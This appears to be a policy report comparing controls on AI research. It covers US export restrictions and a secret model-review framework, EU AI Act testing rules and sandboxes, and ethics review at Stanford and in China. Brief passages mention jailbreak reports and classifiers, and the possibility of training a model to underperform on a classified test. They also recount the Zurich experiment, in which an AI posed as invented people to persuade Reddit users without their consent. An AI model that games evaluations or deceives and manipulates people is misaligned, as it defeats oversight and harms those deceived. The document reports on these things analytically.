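The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the replacement rule as a way to stop companies from evading chip controls by renting computers in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of remote computing power. The rule could slow AI research in China, but it does not require American laboratories to get a licence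 to train or release models at home.

The repeal of the 2025 rule removed the only published control on model weights, five months after the government had restricted two models by letter. Under that rule, a developer could count its training operations and look up which exports needed a licence. Without it, a developer has no published threshold and may learn of a restriction only when it receives a letter.

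### The design of the regime

The June letter and the August framework are separate instruments, and the second is much harder to describe because the text is secret.

| Design choice | Export controls of June | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A letter naming two models | NSA director's designation, using a classified cyber test; threshold secret |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Commerce | NSA director decides which models are covered; who ends a review is unknown |
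| Deadline and default decision | No known deadline; access stayed blocked until Commerce acted | Up to 30 days of government access; effect of a late review unknown |
| Exemptions | Listed partners and certain foreign employees, from 26 June | Models below the threshold; any exemption for research is unknown |
| Conditions attached | New safeguards agreed before release | Confidentiality and security terms for government access; conditions on release unknown |
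| Appeal | A lawsuit | None in the order; any in the framework is unknown |

The 30 days in the order run before a model goes to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long the partner stage can last, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. GPT-5.6 spent 12 days with partners before its clearance. If a future model did the same after a full 30 days with the government, the two stages would take six weeks.

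Thirty days should be enough for some useful testing, since one METR evaluation takes a week or two, but it may not be enough to learn everything officials want to know. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that reviewers might miss risks in that time. It also warns that the order relies on existing budgets and does not settle who will have the resources to build the tests.

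Some of this secrecy may be justified, because a company that had the classified test could train a model to do badly on it, and a detailed list of dangerous skills might help attackers. Those reasons do not apply to the deadline, the appeal process or who decides. An official told Axios that the White House will not necessarily publish information just because it is unclassified. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place.

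The secrecy also affects competition, because a company that has read the criteria can design a model to meet them. The order tells officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and officials have reportedly agreed to give the criteria to those who need them. A small laboratory would first have to persuade an official that it needs them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Congress may be able to force disclosure in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were promising to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry.

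### Who lost access and who got it back

Every outside researcher using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 lost access on 12 June. Those who lost Mythos 5 included selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, though the company did not say how many of them worked on safety. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The loss was therefore greatest for people studying what was new about the withdrawn models.

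No one has published a count of the experiments that stopped. A team running 14-day experiments would have lost one or two, and a team halfway through a study would have had to wait or start again on another model. The uncertainty may have disrupted research more than the loss of 18 days did, because on 12 June nobody outside the government could know whether the ban would last a week or a year. A cautious group would have moved its work to another company's model.

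The people who regained access on 26 June worked for organisations that Anthropic described as operating and defending US critical infrastructure. Anthropic did not mention the biology researchers in that description. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic itself, so listed organisations no longer had to sort their staff by nationality. Users of Fable 5 had to wait until July to regain access.

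OpenAI gave the government the names of its GPT-5.6 partners but publicly described them only as a small group. There is no documented case of a university researcher or a foreign safety institute gaining access through either company's June preview, though some may have, since the lists are not public.

Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. After the letter arrived, AISI's British staff would presumably have needed a licence to continue. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American reviewers could lose an independent check on their results.

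Some effects outlasted the ban. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic agreed to add safeguards before it restored Fable 5, and warned that they would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Security researchers probably had requests flagged more often than other users, because looking for flaws in a program in order to fix them resembles an attack more than most coding does.

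The case may also discourage people from reporting flaws. Hoefer writes that one security researcher who saw the work behind the Amazon report called it defensive research and disputed that it was a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards). Researchers normally report a weakness so that the company can fix it. If a report can lead officials to withdraw the model, a researcher who depends on it has a reason to stay quiet, and a competitor has a reason to send its findings to the government first.

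### Whether this is licensing

The June letter was literally a licensing requirement, since it forbade Anthropic to give foreigners access to two models without a licence. In practice, Americans lost access too. The dispute is about everything that happened afterwards.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the separate steps amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's best models in one evening, and waited for clearance before releasing it broadly. A company in that position might treat a request as an order, even though compliance is officially voluntary.

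The administration points to the text of its order, which allows developers to decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service listed this as a weakness, because a major developer that stayed out would escape review. OpenAI called the limited preview a "short-term step" towards wider release. It later praised the Astra review, but this is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse, since a company awaiting approval has little to gain from criticising the people who grant it.

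Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, and its account mentions no refusal to be reviewed. This fits poorly with the think tank's claim that the administration is punishing companies that do not comply with its requests. The lesson for other companies may be worse than the think tank suggests, because Anthropic cooperated and still lost its product in the week it launched. Under a formal licence, the company would at least have known what it was allowed to sell and on what grounds officials could withdraw that permission.

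There is a reasonable case for a short hold. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need time to write and install repairs. If they get the model a few weeks early, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic had accepted this reasoning in April when it limited the first Mythos release. A hold of a few weeks also adds little regulatory lag, so the lost benefit in the inequality given earlier is small, and even a modest chance of a serious attack could justify the hold.

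The June action is harder to defend on these grounds. Anthropic said the demonstration it saw had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. One report, based on a single source, attributed part of their concern to a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos, though Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

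The restriction was also a poor match for the danger. An American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one, yet the letter restricted only foreigners. It stopped domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign customers from its American ones. CyberScoop reports that the eventual agreement with Commerce required new guardrails and classifiers (programs that detect forbidden requests) meant to address jailbreaks, which dealt with the problem more directly. Officials could have asked for these before the launch, when a delay would not have interrupted anyone's work.

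The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects more to officials making such decisions without oversight. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over an attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk", so outsiders could not easily tell whether security or a grudge had motivated the action. The think tank imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would not be able to detect it under a secret framework.

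The threat of another letter constrains some developers more than others, depending on how they release their models. Anthropic could obey in an evening because its models ran on computers it controlled. A developer that has published its weights cannot recall them, and the export regulations also don't cover published information. Government pressure therefore falls hardest on companies that keep their models closed, even though they are best able to withdraw a model that proves dangerous.

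## Test permits and regulatory waivers in the EU and the United States

The European Union's 2024 AI Act, which regulates AI products, does not require official approval for training runs or laboratory tests. Developers need permission only to test certain systems on real people before release. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has proposed letting companies apply for waivers from federal rules that hinder them.

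The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The regulation widened the options for real-world testing and gave governments another year to set up supervised test programmes, but left the Act's research exclusions unchanged.

### Where the research exclusions end

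Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains both exclusions. Article 2(6) covers AI systems and models developed and used only for scientific research. For example, it would cover a program that a university built to predict protein shapes for its own biologists' research. If a hospital later used the program to choose treatments, the exclusion would no longer apply, because research would not be the program's only purpose.

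Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model from the Act until the system or model goes on the market or into service. The purpose of the work does not matter, so a company building a commercial chatbot has the same freedom as a university, and regulators do not have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

A company can lose the EU's research exclusion without selling anything. A model is on the market once someone supplies it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. A system is in service once its developer starts using it for its intended purpose. A bank that builds a credit-scoring program and tests it on old records is still doing research, but the exclusion ends when the bank begins scoring its own customers. Open-source systems have a separate exclusion, but it does not cover high-risk or prohibited uses, or systems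 with transparency duties.

Other laws still apply during the research. A team that trains a model on personal data must follow EU data protection law from the start, whether or not it ever releases the model.

Most safety testing of unreleased models fits within Article 2(8) because it can take place in a simulated setting, such as a mock office for testing whether a model will deceive its user. The article does not seem to cover studies of models already on the market, though the Act places most of its duties on companies that supply AI systems or use them in their work. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds a ban that could affect testers directly. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence. The preamble says this exception can include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system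 misbehave to check its safeguards. Researchers may therefore be able to run such tests in some EU countries but not others.

### Taking a test outside the laboratory

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, or trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The developer of a high-risk system can use the procedure in Article 60 for such testing. High-risk systems include some AI components of regulated products and systems for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, education and biometric identification.

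Suppose a company has built a program that ranks job applicants. It can test the program on old applications without telling anyone. To test it on current applicants at a partner firm, the company must first write a plan describing the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act in the country where the test will take place.

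The authority has 30 days to respond. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* explains that silence after that counts as approval, unless national law requires an explicit decision. If the authority is overloaded, the company could therefore start testing after 30 days in one member state but wait indefinitely in another. The company must also register the test, and any ethics review that other laws require still applies.

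Each applicant must then give informed consent before taking part. The information provided must include the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*. Law enforcement tests are exempt if asking for consent would make them impossible.

The test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. During that time the authority can demand information, inspect without warning, and suspend or end the test. The company remains liable for any damage.

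In return, the company can test the program on real people before completing a conformity assessment, the process of showing that a product meets the Act's requirements. This permission is less useful for now because the Omnibus postponed those requirements until 2 December 2027 for hiring programs and other listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a company may find it easier to release a product than to apply for a test permit.

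A sensible plan would cover several versions of the program, so the company would not have to wait another 30 days after each improvement.

Article 60 is less useful to independent researchers, because only a system's provider or prospective provider can apply. A university group that wanted to check whether an unreleased hiring program treats women fairly in practice would need the company's cooperation. The Act also does not require the company to publish what it learned, and the public can see the test's registration only if the company agrees. For systems that are not high-risk, such as ordinary chatbots, the Act does not set out how to conduct a real-world test outside a supervised programme.

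The Omnibus extended Article 60 to more regulated products, including medical devices. For others, such as cars, aircraft and machinery, the new *Article 60a* lets each country decide whether to allow real-world tests. A country that does so must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, before using it. The manufacturer and the authority must agree on a plan, but the framework doesn't have to include Article 60's 30-day rule, so a carmaker might have to wait indefinitely for an answer.

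### What a sandbox relaxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. The AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox or take part in one, but companies join voluntarily.

An applicant should receive a decision within three months, according to the European Commission's *Article 58*. If the application is accepted, the company and the authority agree on a plan covering the aims, methods, conditions and timetable, and the authority advises the company on how to comply with the law. The Act sets no maximum length for a company's participation.

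ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, which includes the 2026 changes, sets out the main relaxation. Authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them actively helped to supervise the project and gave guidance on compliance.

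Protection from fines under the AI Act may help companies less than it appears, since most of the Act's duties begin at release, after a company has left the sandbox. Protection from fines under data protection law could matter more, because that law already applies during development. But an EU regulation that bars data protection authorities from imposing fines may conflict with the laws that give them their powers, so companies cannot be sure of that protection.

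Article 59, which the Omnibus did not amend, lets sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if the project serves a substantial public interest, such as health, public safety or transport, and anonymous or artificial data would not suffice. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) points to the demanding condition that the processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people the data describes. A hospital could use old patient records to develop a diagnostic program in a sandbox, but could not use that processing to change those patients' treatment.

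Participants remain liable for harm to others, and the authority can suspend or end a test if nobody can adequately reduce a serious risk.

When a project finishes, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. Officials who later assess the product must count the report in its favour and speed up their work to a reasonable extent. The Commission can read the report only if the company agrees, and it becomes public only if both the company and the national authority explicitly agree. A company whose system failed has a reason to refuse, and its competitors might then repeat the mistake. National authorities must also publish their annual reports on incidents and lessons, or abstracts of them, but an abstract could leave out most of what another researcher would need.

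Few sandboxes exist so far. In August 2025, only Spain had one in operation, according to a count that Marcelin used in April 2026. Five other countries were setting theirs up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced plans. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems. All member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to set one up, but the Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, more than six years after the Commission first proposed AI sandboxes.

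The delay is partly due to a shortage of rules and staff. In April 2026 the Commission had still not adopted its detailed rules on sandboxes, so countries had to design their own and train people to run them. Marcelin warns that authorities may end up with unequal resources, and that companies may choose less strict authorities. The Omnibus also allows the EU's AI Office to run a sandbox for systems whose maker built the underlying general-purpose model. The Office does not have to create this sandbox, but if it does, most products from frontier developers would probably go there.

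### American waivers

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025. Under the bill, a company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for a waiver or modification of a federal rule so that it could test an AI product or offer it temporarily. Akin's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* explains that OSTP would coordinate the review with the agencies responsible for the rule.

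The applicant would have to explain how the project benefits consumers or the economy, list the foreseeable risks and say how it would reduce them. A waiver would last up to two years and could be renewed for a total of up to ten, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. The company would have to tell the public that it was taking part and report any harm to regulators within 72 hours. Congress would receive regular reports on how often agencies waived or changed their rules, which could help lawmakers identify outdated rules.

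Legisletter's *S. 2750* describes review deadlines as short as 90 days. OSTP would have a year after enactment to start the programme, which would run for 12 years. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act*, and no company can obtain a waiver under it until it becomes law. It will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before that Congress ends in January 2027.

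| Design choice | EU test permit (Article 60) | EU sandbox | SANDBOX Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Testing a high-risk system in the real world before release | None; companies join voluntarily | A company wants relief from a federal rule |
| Decision-maker | National market surveillance authority | National authority, or possibly the AI Office | OSTP, with the agencies whose rules are involved |
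| Time to decide | 30 days; silence counts as approval in some countries | Three months | As short as 90 days |
| Duration | Six months, plus one extension of six | Set in the plan | Two years, renewable up to ten |
| What is relaxed | Conformity assessment before the test | Fines; some limits on reusing data | The federal rule named in the waiver |
| What the public learns | The test's registration, if the company agrees | Annual reports or abstracts; exit report if both sides agree | Which companies take part |

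The bill would do little for research on frontier models, because no federal statute requires a licence to train or test one. A waiver would help more with products restricted by older rules, such as medical devices and driverless vehicles. Those rules can still delay research if the only realistic test involves the public.

Utah has a similar program under state law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* credits the state with pioneering a sandbox for all industries in 2021. Utah's 2024 AI law added regulatory mitigation agreements, which a state AI office negotiates with a company and the relevant agencies. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once. It might lower the company's fines or give it time to correct a violation before it has to pay a fine. These agreements are closer to the EU's protection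 from fines than to the waivers in Cruz's bill, and they give no relief from federal rules.

### Evidence from finance

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance, where regulators have used them longest. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology. But regulators choose which companies enter and probably pick promising ones, so investors might have backed many of them anyway. Investment is also a poor measure of scientific progress, since a company can attract money without publishing anything.

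A World Bank study of 73 financial sandboxes found that tests lasted from three months to two years, and more than two thirds took at least a year. If AI sandboxes are similar, a company that waits three months for a decision and then tests for a year will spend a fifth of the time waiting. A three-month wait is tolerable for a product trial but far too long for a team whose experiments take two weeks. The World Bank also warned that paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits of sandboxes.

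Some evidence suggests that regulators learn from these programmes. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines relaxed its rules so that two telephone companies could try out mobile payments under close supervision, and five years later it published guidelines on electronic money. In AI, Spain's regulator used its early sandbox experience to write compliance guidelines, which it published in December 2025. These guidelines may help companies that never entered the sandbox, but they do not replace data on how the systems performed.

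The results from finance may not carry over to AI. A financial company often needs a licence before it can serve customers, so a sandbox can remove that barrier. Under the AI Act, most companies will assess their own products and need no approval to sell them. An AI sandbox therefore mainly offers advice, which a small company without lawyers may value but a large one can buy elsewhere.

### The people in the test

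Consumer groups object that a waiver can remove protections from people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The National Consumer Law Center's *Letter opposing S.2750* objects to a bill that would let the White House waive federal law for up to a decade. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, warned that the White House could exempt AI companies from nearly any federal regulation.

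Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee replies that the bill would let developers experiment "while still preserving accountability". The chip designer Arm, a supporter quoted in the committee's *WTAS*, argued that a transparent waiver process would reduce the uncertainty that slows innovation. Some waivers would also do the public very little harm. For example, a rule that requires mirrors for a human driver protects nobody in a driverless car, and waiving it might allow a safer design.

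The reply is weaker where the waived rule still protects someone. Suppose a waiver freed a lender from having to explain why it refused a loan. A rejected applicant would not learn what had gone wrong from a notice that the lender was in a sandbox, and a duty to report harm within 72 hours helps only if somebody recognises the harm. Article 60 gives people in a test more protection, because in most cases they must agree beforehand and the test must end within a year.

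Ten years is also a long time for an experiment. Even in the first two years, a company could replace its AI system several times, and the risks officials assessed in the original application might be very different from those of the product the public was using. A shorter waiver, with consent where practical and a duty to publish the results, would answer much of the objection and still allow the test.

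## Ethics review of AI projects at Stanford and in China

University researchers in the United States usually need approval from an institutional review board (IRB) to experiment on people. The IRB is a committee that judges whether the risks to participants are reasonable. Most AI research never reaches an IRB, because it studies programs rather than people. Stanford University and the Chinese government have set up reviews that cover more AI research. Stanford holds back grant money until researchers have answered a panel's questions about their project's effects on society. China requires approval from an ethics committee, whoever pays for the work.

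### What an IRB may not consider

The institutional review board (IRB) system grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The Common Rule, the federal regulation behind the boards, therefore protects the people who take part in a study. It excludes "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge", such as effects on public policy, from the risks a board may weigh. Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, a set of instructions for grant applicants, quotes this restriction.

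A project without human subjects normally gets no review. If a team trains a model to predict which chemicals are toxic, an IRB will probably decline to review the project, even though somebody could use the model to design a poison. Most tests of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack would go unreviewed for the same reason.

A project with human subjects is reviewed only for what happens to them. David Magnus, a bioethicist who helped found Stanford's ethics review of AI projects, gives an example in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*. A team developing wearable robots had thought carefully about the risks to people who would try them in the laboratory, but not about the privacy problems that might arise once the public wore them.

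The limit is defensible, because almost any finding might do harm eventually, and a board that could weigh every later use could block almost anything on a guess. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, has proposed a smaller change in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*. It recommends that IRBs also try to reduce risks to living people whom a study endangers without enrolling them. That might help pedestrians near a driverless-car test, but not somebody harmed years later by a published method.

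### A Stanford grant from application to approval

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds AI research on campus. The review is a condition of HAI's grants, and funders of biology had used grant conditions for decades. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the review handled several proposals, including one from professors of medicine and electrical engineering for a sensor that measures stress at work.

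Each team must submit a statement of about a page with its proposal. The statement lists the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, gives a principle for reducing each risk, and explains how the research design follows it. The stress team wrote that oppressive employers or repressive governments might use the sensor for surveillance. The team promised to take privacy seriously but offered no specific protections.

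HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals first and sends the ethics panel only those it wants to fund. At least two professors then read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different discipline, and privately score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. Researchers receive the first comments without the reviewers' names, so that reviewers can criticize a colleague's proposal without risking a personal conflict.

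The panel asked the stress team which design features would address the risks. After meeting with one of the review's chairs, the team explained how it would protect its data, but not what would happen once a company sold the sensor. It then promised to describe the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, and the review recommended funding.

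The promise would do little to stop an employer from misusing a commercial version. The review got firmer commitments, which an outsider could check, from a larger project on AI tutors. That team agreed to design its systems assuming a teacher would be in the room, and to test them with diverse groups of students.

If a team and the panel cannot agree, HAI's executive leadership decides. The panel can recommend against funding, but Bernstein and colleagues describe this as a last resort.

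### Results from the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked the researchers on 16 projects (39% of the total) to respond to its comments, including all six large projects and ten of the seed projects. It eventually supported every project, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

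Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), the version of the study published in the journal PNAS, reports that 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). All the respondents said they would submit to the review again.

The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Only four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, and one of those four was considering making privacy the project's main question. Six more expected the review to shape work that had barely started. Five thought it had changed nothing, and another had already collected the data the panel was worried about.

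Michael Bernstein, the computer scientist who first proposed the review, expected complaints about red tape and was surprised to get so few. But these researchers had all won grants, and many may have hoped for more grants from the same institute. A few had applied partly because of the review, and no one from 12 seed projects answered the survey. Among respondents whom the panel had not asked for a reply, 37% said they would take part again only if they had to.

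The study had no comparison group and no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand. It is decent evidence that researchers will tolerate a light review, but weaker evidence that the review changes research. The survey could not measure whether any project did less harm, which might take years to find out.

Earlier studies of ethics review at AI conferences did not examine whether the reviews shape research, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). Comparing drafts of a paper would show this more reliably than asking its authors whether they had changed anything. Conferences review projects late. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, but the authors had already done the work. Stanford chose to review projects at the funding stage because at that point a team can still change its data,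 partners or design.

### Growth and scale

By November 2024 the review had covered over 160 proposals and more than 250 researchers, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research. The panel and the researchers discussed bias as a risk in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The letter does not give the number of refusals.

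It does describe one case where the review seems to have improved safety. A team planning a model to predict toxicity realised from examples in the instructions that somebody could use it to develop toxic chemicals. The panel asked for stronger precautions. After consulting federal officials, companies and other scientists, the researchers found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily came back for help. The review then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

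Stanford HAI still requires the ethics review. Proposals for its *2026 Seed Grants* are due on 18 August and the institute promises an answer in November, so the scientific and ethics reviews together take about three months. Most of that wait would exist without the ethics review, and one approval covers a whole project.

The founders hoped that other universities and companies would copy the review. It began expanding beyond HAI into other areas of engineering and technology, according to The Stanford Daily, but the 2024 letter names no other university that has adopted it. A federal version could have more influence. The CHIPS and Science Act directs the NSF to include ethical, social, safety and security considerations in its review of proposals, according to UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024). The Stanford group suggested adding one or two reviewers to existing panels, which would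 take less work than setting up a separate process.

Magnus considers scale the biggest challenge, since a university might have 400 or even 4,000 proposals to review. In the first year, about 15 professors reviewed the seed proposals, with two readers for each proposal, so each professor read about five on average. At that rate, 4,000 proposals would require about 1,700 professors. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff could screen out about half the proposals first, but the rest would still require about 850 professors.

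Some researchers also worried about giving such a panel a veto. An engineer told the interviewers that a topic with worrying consequences needs more study. Bernstein and colleagues reply that academic freedom is safe because researchers can look for money elsewhere, but they recognise that this argument would be weaker if many funders adopted the same review. Company laboratories are not currently bound by the review.

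### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich had no comparable control over funding. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against, revealed that researchers from the university had secretly used AI to post there. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could change people's minds.

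The model posted more than a thousand comments. It posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. For some replies, another model had guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, but The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* found that the researchers had told the model that users had given informed consent.

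The university at first stood by its approval of the study. It later emerged that the committee had warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes. A spokesperson said the committee's decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers did not follow the recommendations.

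The university formally warned the lead researcher, though it judged the risks to users minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands of the researchers, who decided not to publish their results. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would contact online communities before future experiments.

The researchers argued that the importance of studying AI persuasion justified breaking the forum's rules. They were right that the subject matters, since people who want to manipulate a forum would not seek a committee's approval. It is also hard to test persuasion realistically on people who know they are arguing with a machine. But the researchers ignored the committee, deceived the users and produced no useful public knowledge, because other scientists never got published results. A binding review might have led to a version that the moderators would accept, or stopped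 the experiment before anyone took part.

Stanford's panel would not have filled this gap, because it leaves participant risks to the IRB. A similar study at Stanford would have needed the IRB's approval before researchers could collect data.

### China's ethics approval

China adopted general trial measures for ethics review of science and technology in 2023. Institutions review their own projects, and outside experts also examine certain high-risk work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies began consulting on separate rules for AI in August 2025 and issued them on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. The ministry announced them on 3 April.

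China's AI ethics rules are final, although their title includes the word "trial". They took effect on the day they were issued, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. They cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, hospitals and companies must comply. The rules have no compute threshold and no exemption for safety research.

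"Public order" could give reviewers a political reason to object. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the 2025 draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The translation describes one purpose of the reviews as confirming that the technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A study of how chatbots discuss protests might raise that concern even if it endangered no one.

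The head of a project applies to the ethics committee of their institution. If the institution has no suitable committee, a local service centre can do the review. The application must describe the algorithms, data, funding, tests and expected users, and include a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members then meet to consider the project's social value, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy.

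The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, require changes or refuse it, and can take longer for complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the appeal has good enough grounds, the committee must make a new decision within seven working days. Two members can review projects no riskier than daily life, and minor changes to approved work, under a simplified procedure.

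Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, which might include some brain implants;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk, such as driverless cars.

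The institution's committee must first approve a listed project. Provincial or national authorities then convene a group of experts, who have another 30 days to check the committee's decision. The committee makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion.

The two reviews together can take 60 days, even without an extension. A team that needed both before every 14-day experiment would complete about five experiments a year instead of 26. With one application for the whole programme, it could complete about 22. The simplified procedure for minor changes suggests that a single application for the programme is possible, but the rules do not specify how much work one application may cover. They also do not treat silence as approval, so the team presumably has to wait if a decision is late.

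The Chinese rules allow an exemption from expert review where another approval or registration procedure, such as the one for generative AI services, already checks compliance with ethical requirements. Without it, many Chinese models might need the review, because a general-purpose chatbot can influence public opinion. The exemption probably helps companies launching products more than researchers. A university testing the persuasiveness of a model it will never release may have no other approval to rely on.

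In a public emergency, a committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours. For a listed project, it should finish within 36 hours, before the experts begin their review.

After approval, the committee must check a project at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the list, and may suspend or end it if the risks change. Institutions must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and file annual reports there. The rules set no fines of their own but refer violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, so the penalty for skipping a review depends on which law applies.

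There is still little evidence about how the reviews work in practice, and there are no public figures yet on refusals or waiting times. In May 2026 the ministry started a pilot programme in provinces and cities that host national zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). GMT8 Press reports that the programme's tasks include organising expert reviews, developing standards for committees and setting up systems to report risks. The approval requirement therefore took effect while officials were still working out how to run the reviews.

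### Who judges, and who finds out

| Design choice | Stanford | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Seeking a grant from HAI or another participating funder | AI research or development that may pose ethical risks |
| Decision-maker | Faculty panel advises; the funder decides | The institution's committee or a service centre; outside experts check listed projects |
| Deadline and default decision | Set by the grant timetable; money stays withheld | 30 days, plus 30 for listed projects; work presumably stays blocked |
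| Exemptions | Work with other funding | No expert review where another approval covers ethics |
| Conditions attached | Commitments in the statement; annual report | Changes the committee requires; checks every six or 12 months |
| Appeal | HAI's leadership settles disagreements | The same committee |

In both systems, people from the same university or company as the applicants make most of the decisions. Stanford's panelists gain little if a particular project goes ahead. A Chinese company, however, has to fund the committee that reviews its products. The rules require the company to let the committee work independently, but members may still find it hard to reject a product their employer wants to sell. The company receives much of the benefit *B* while other people may bear most of the harm *H*, so its committee may be too lenient.

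Outside experts reduce this problem for listed projects, and a service centre is not allowed to carry out both reviews of the same project. But the experts could be too strict, like any reviewer who is blamed for harm but gets no credit for discoveries.

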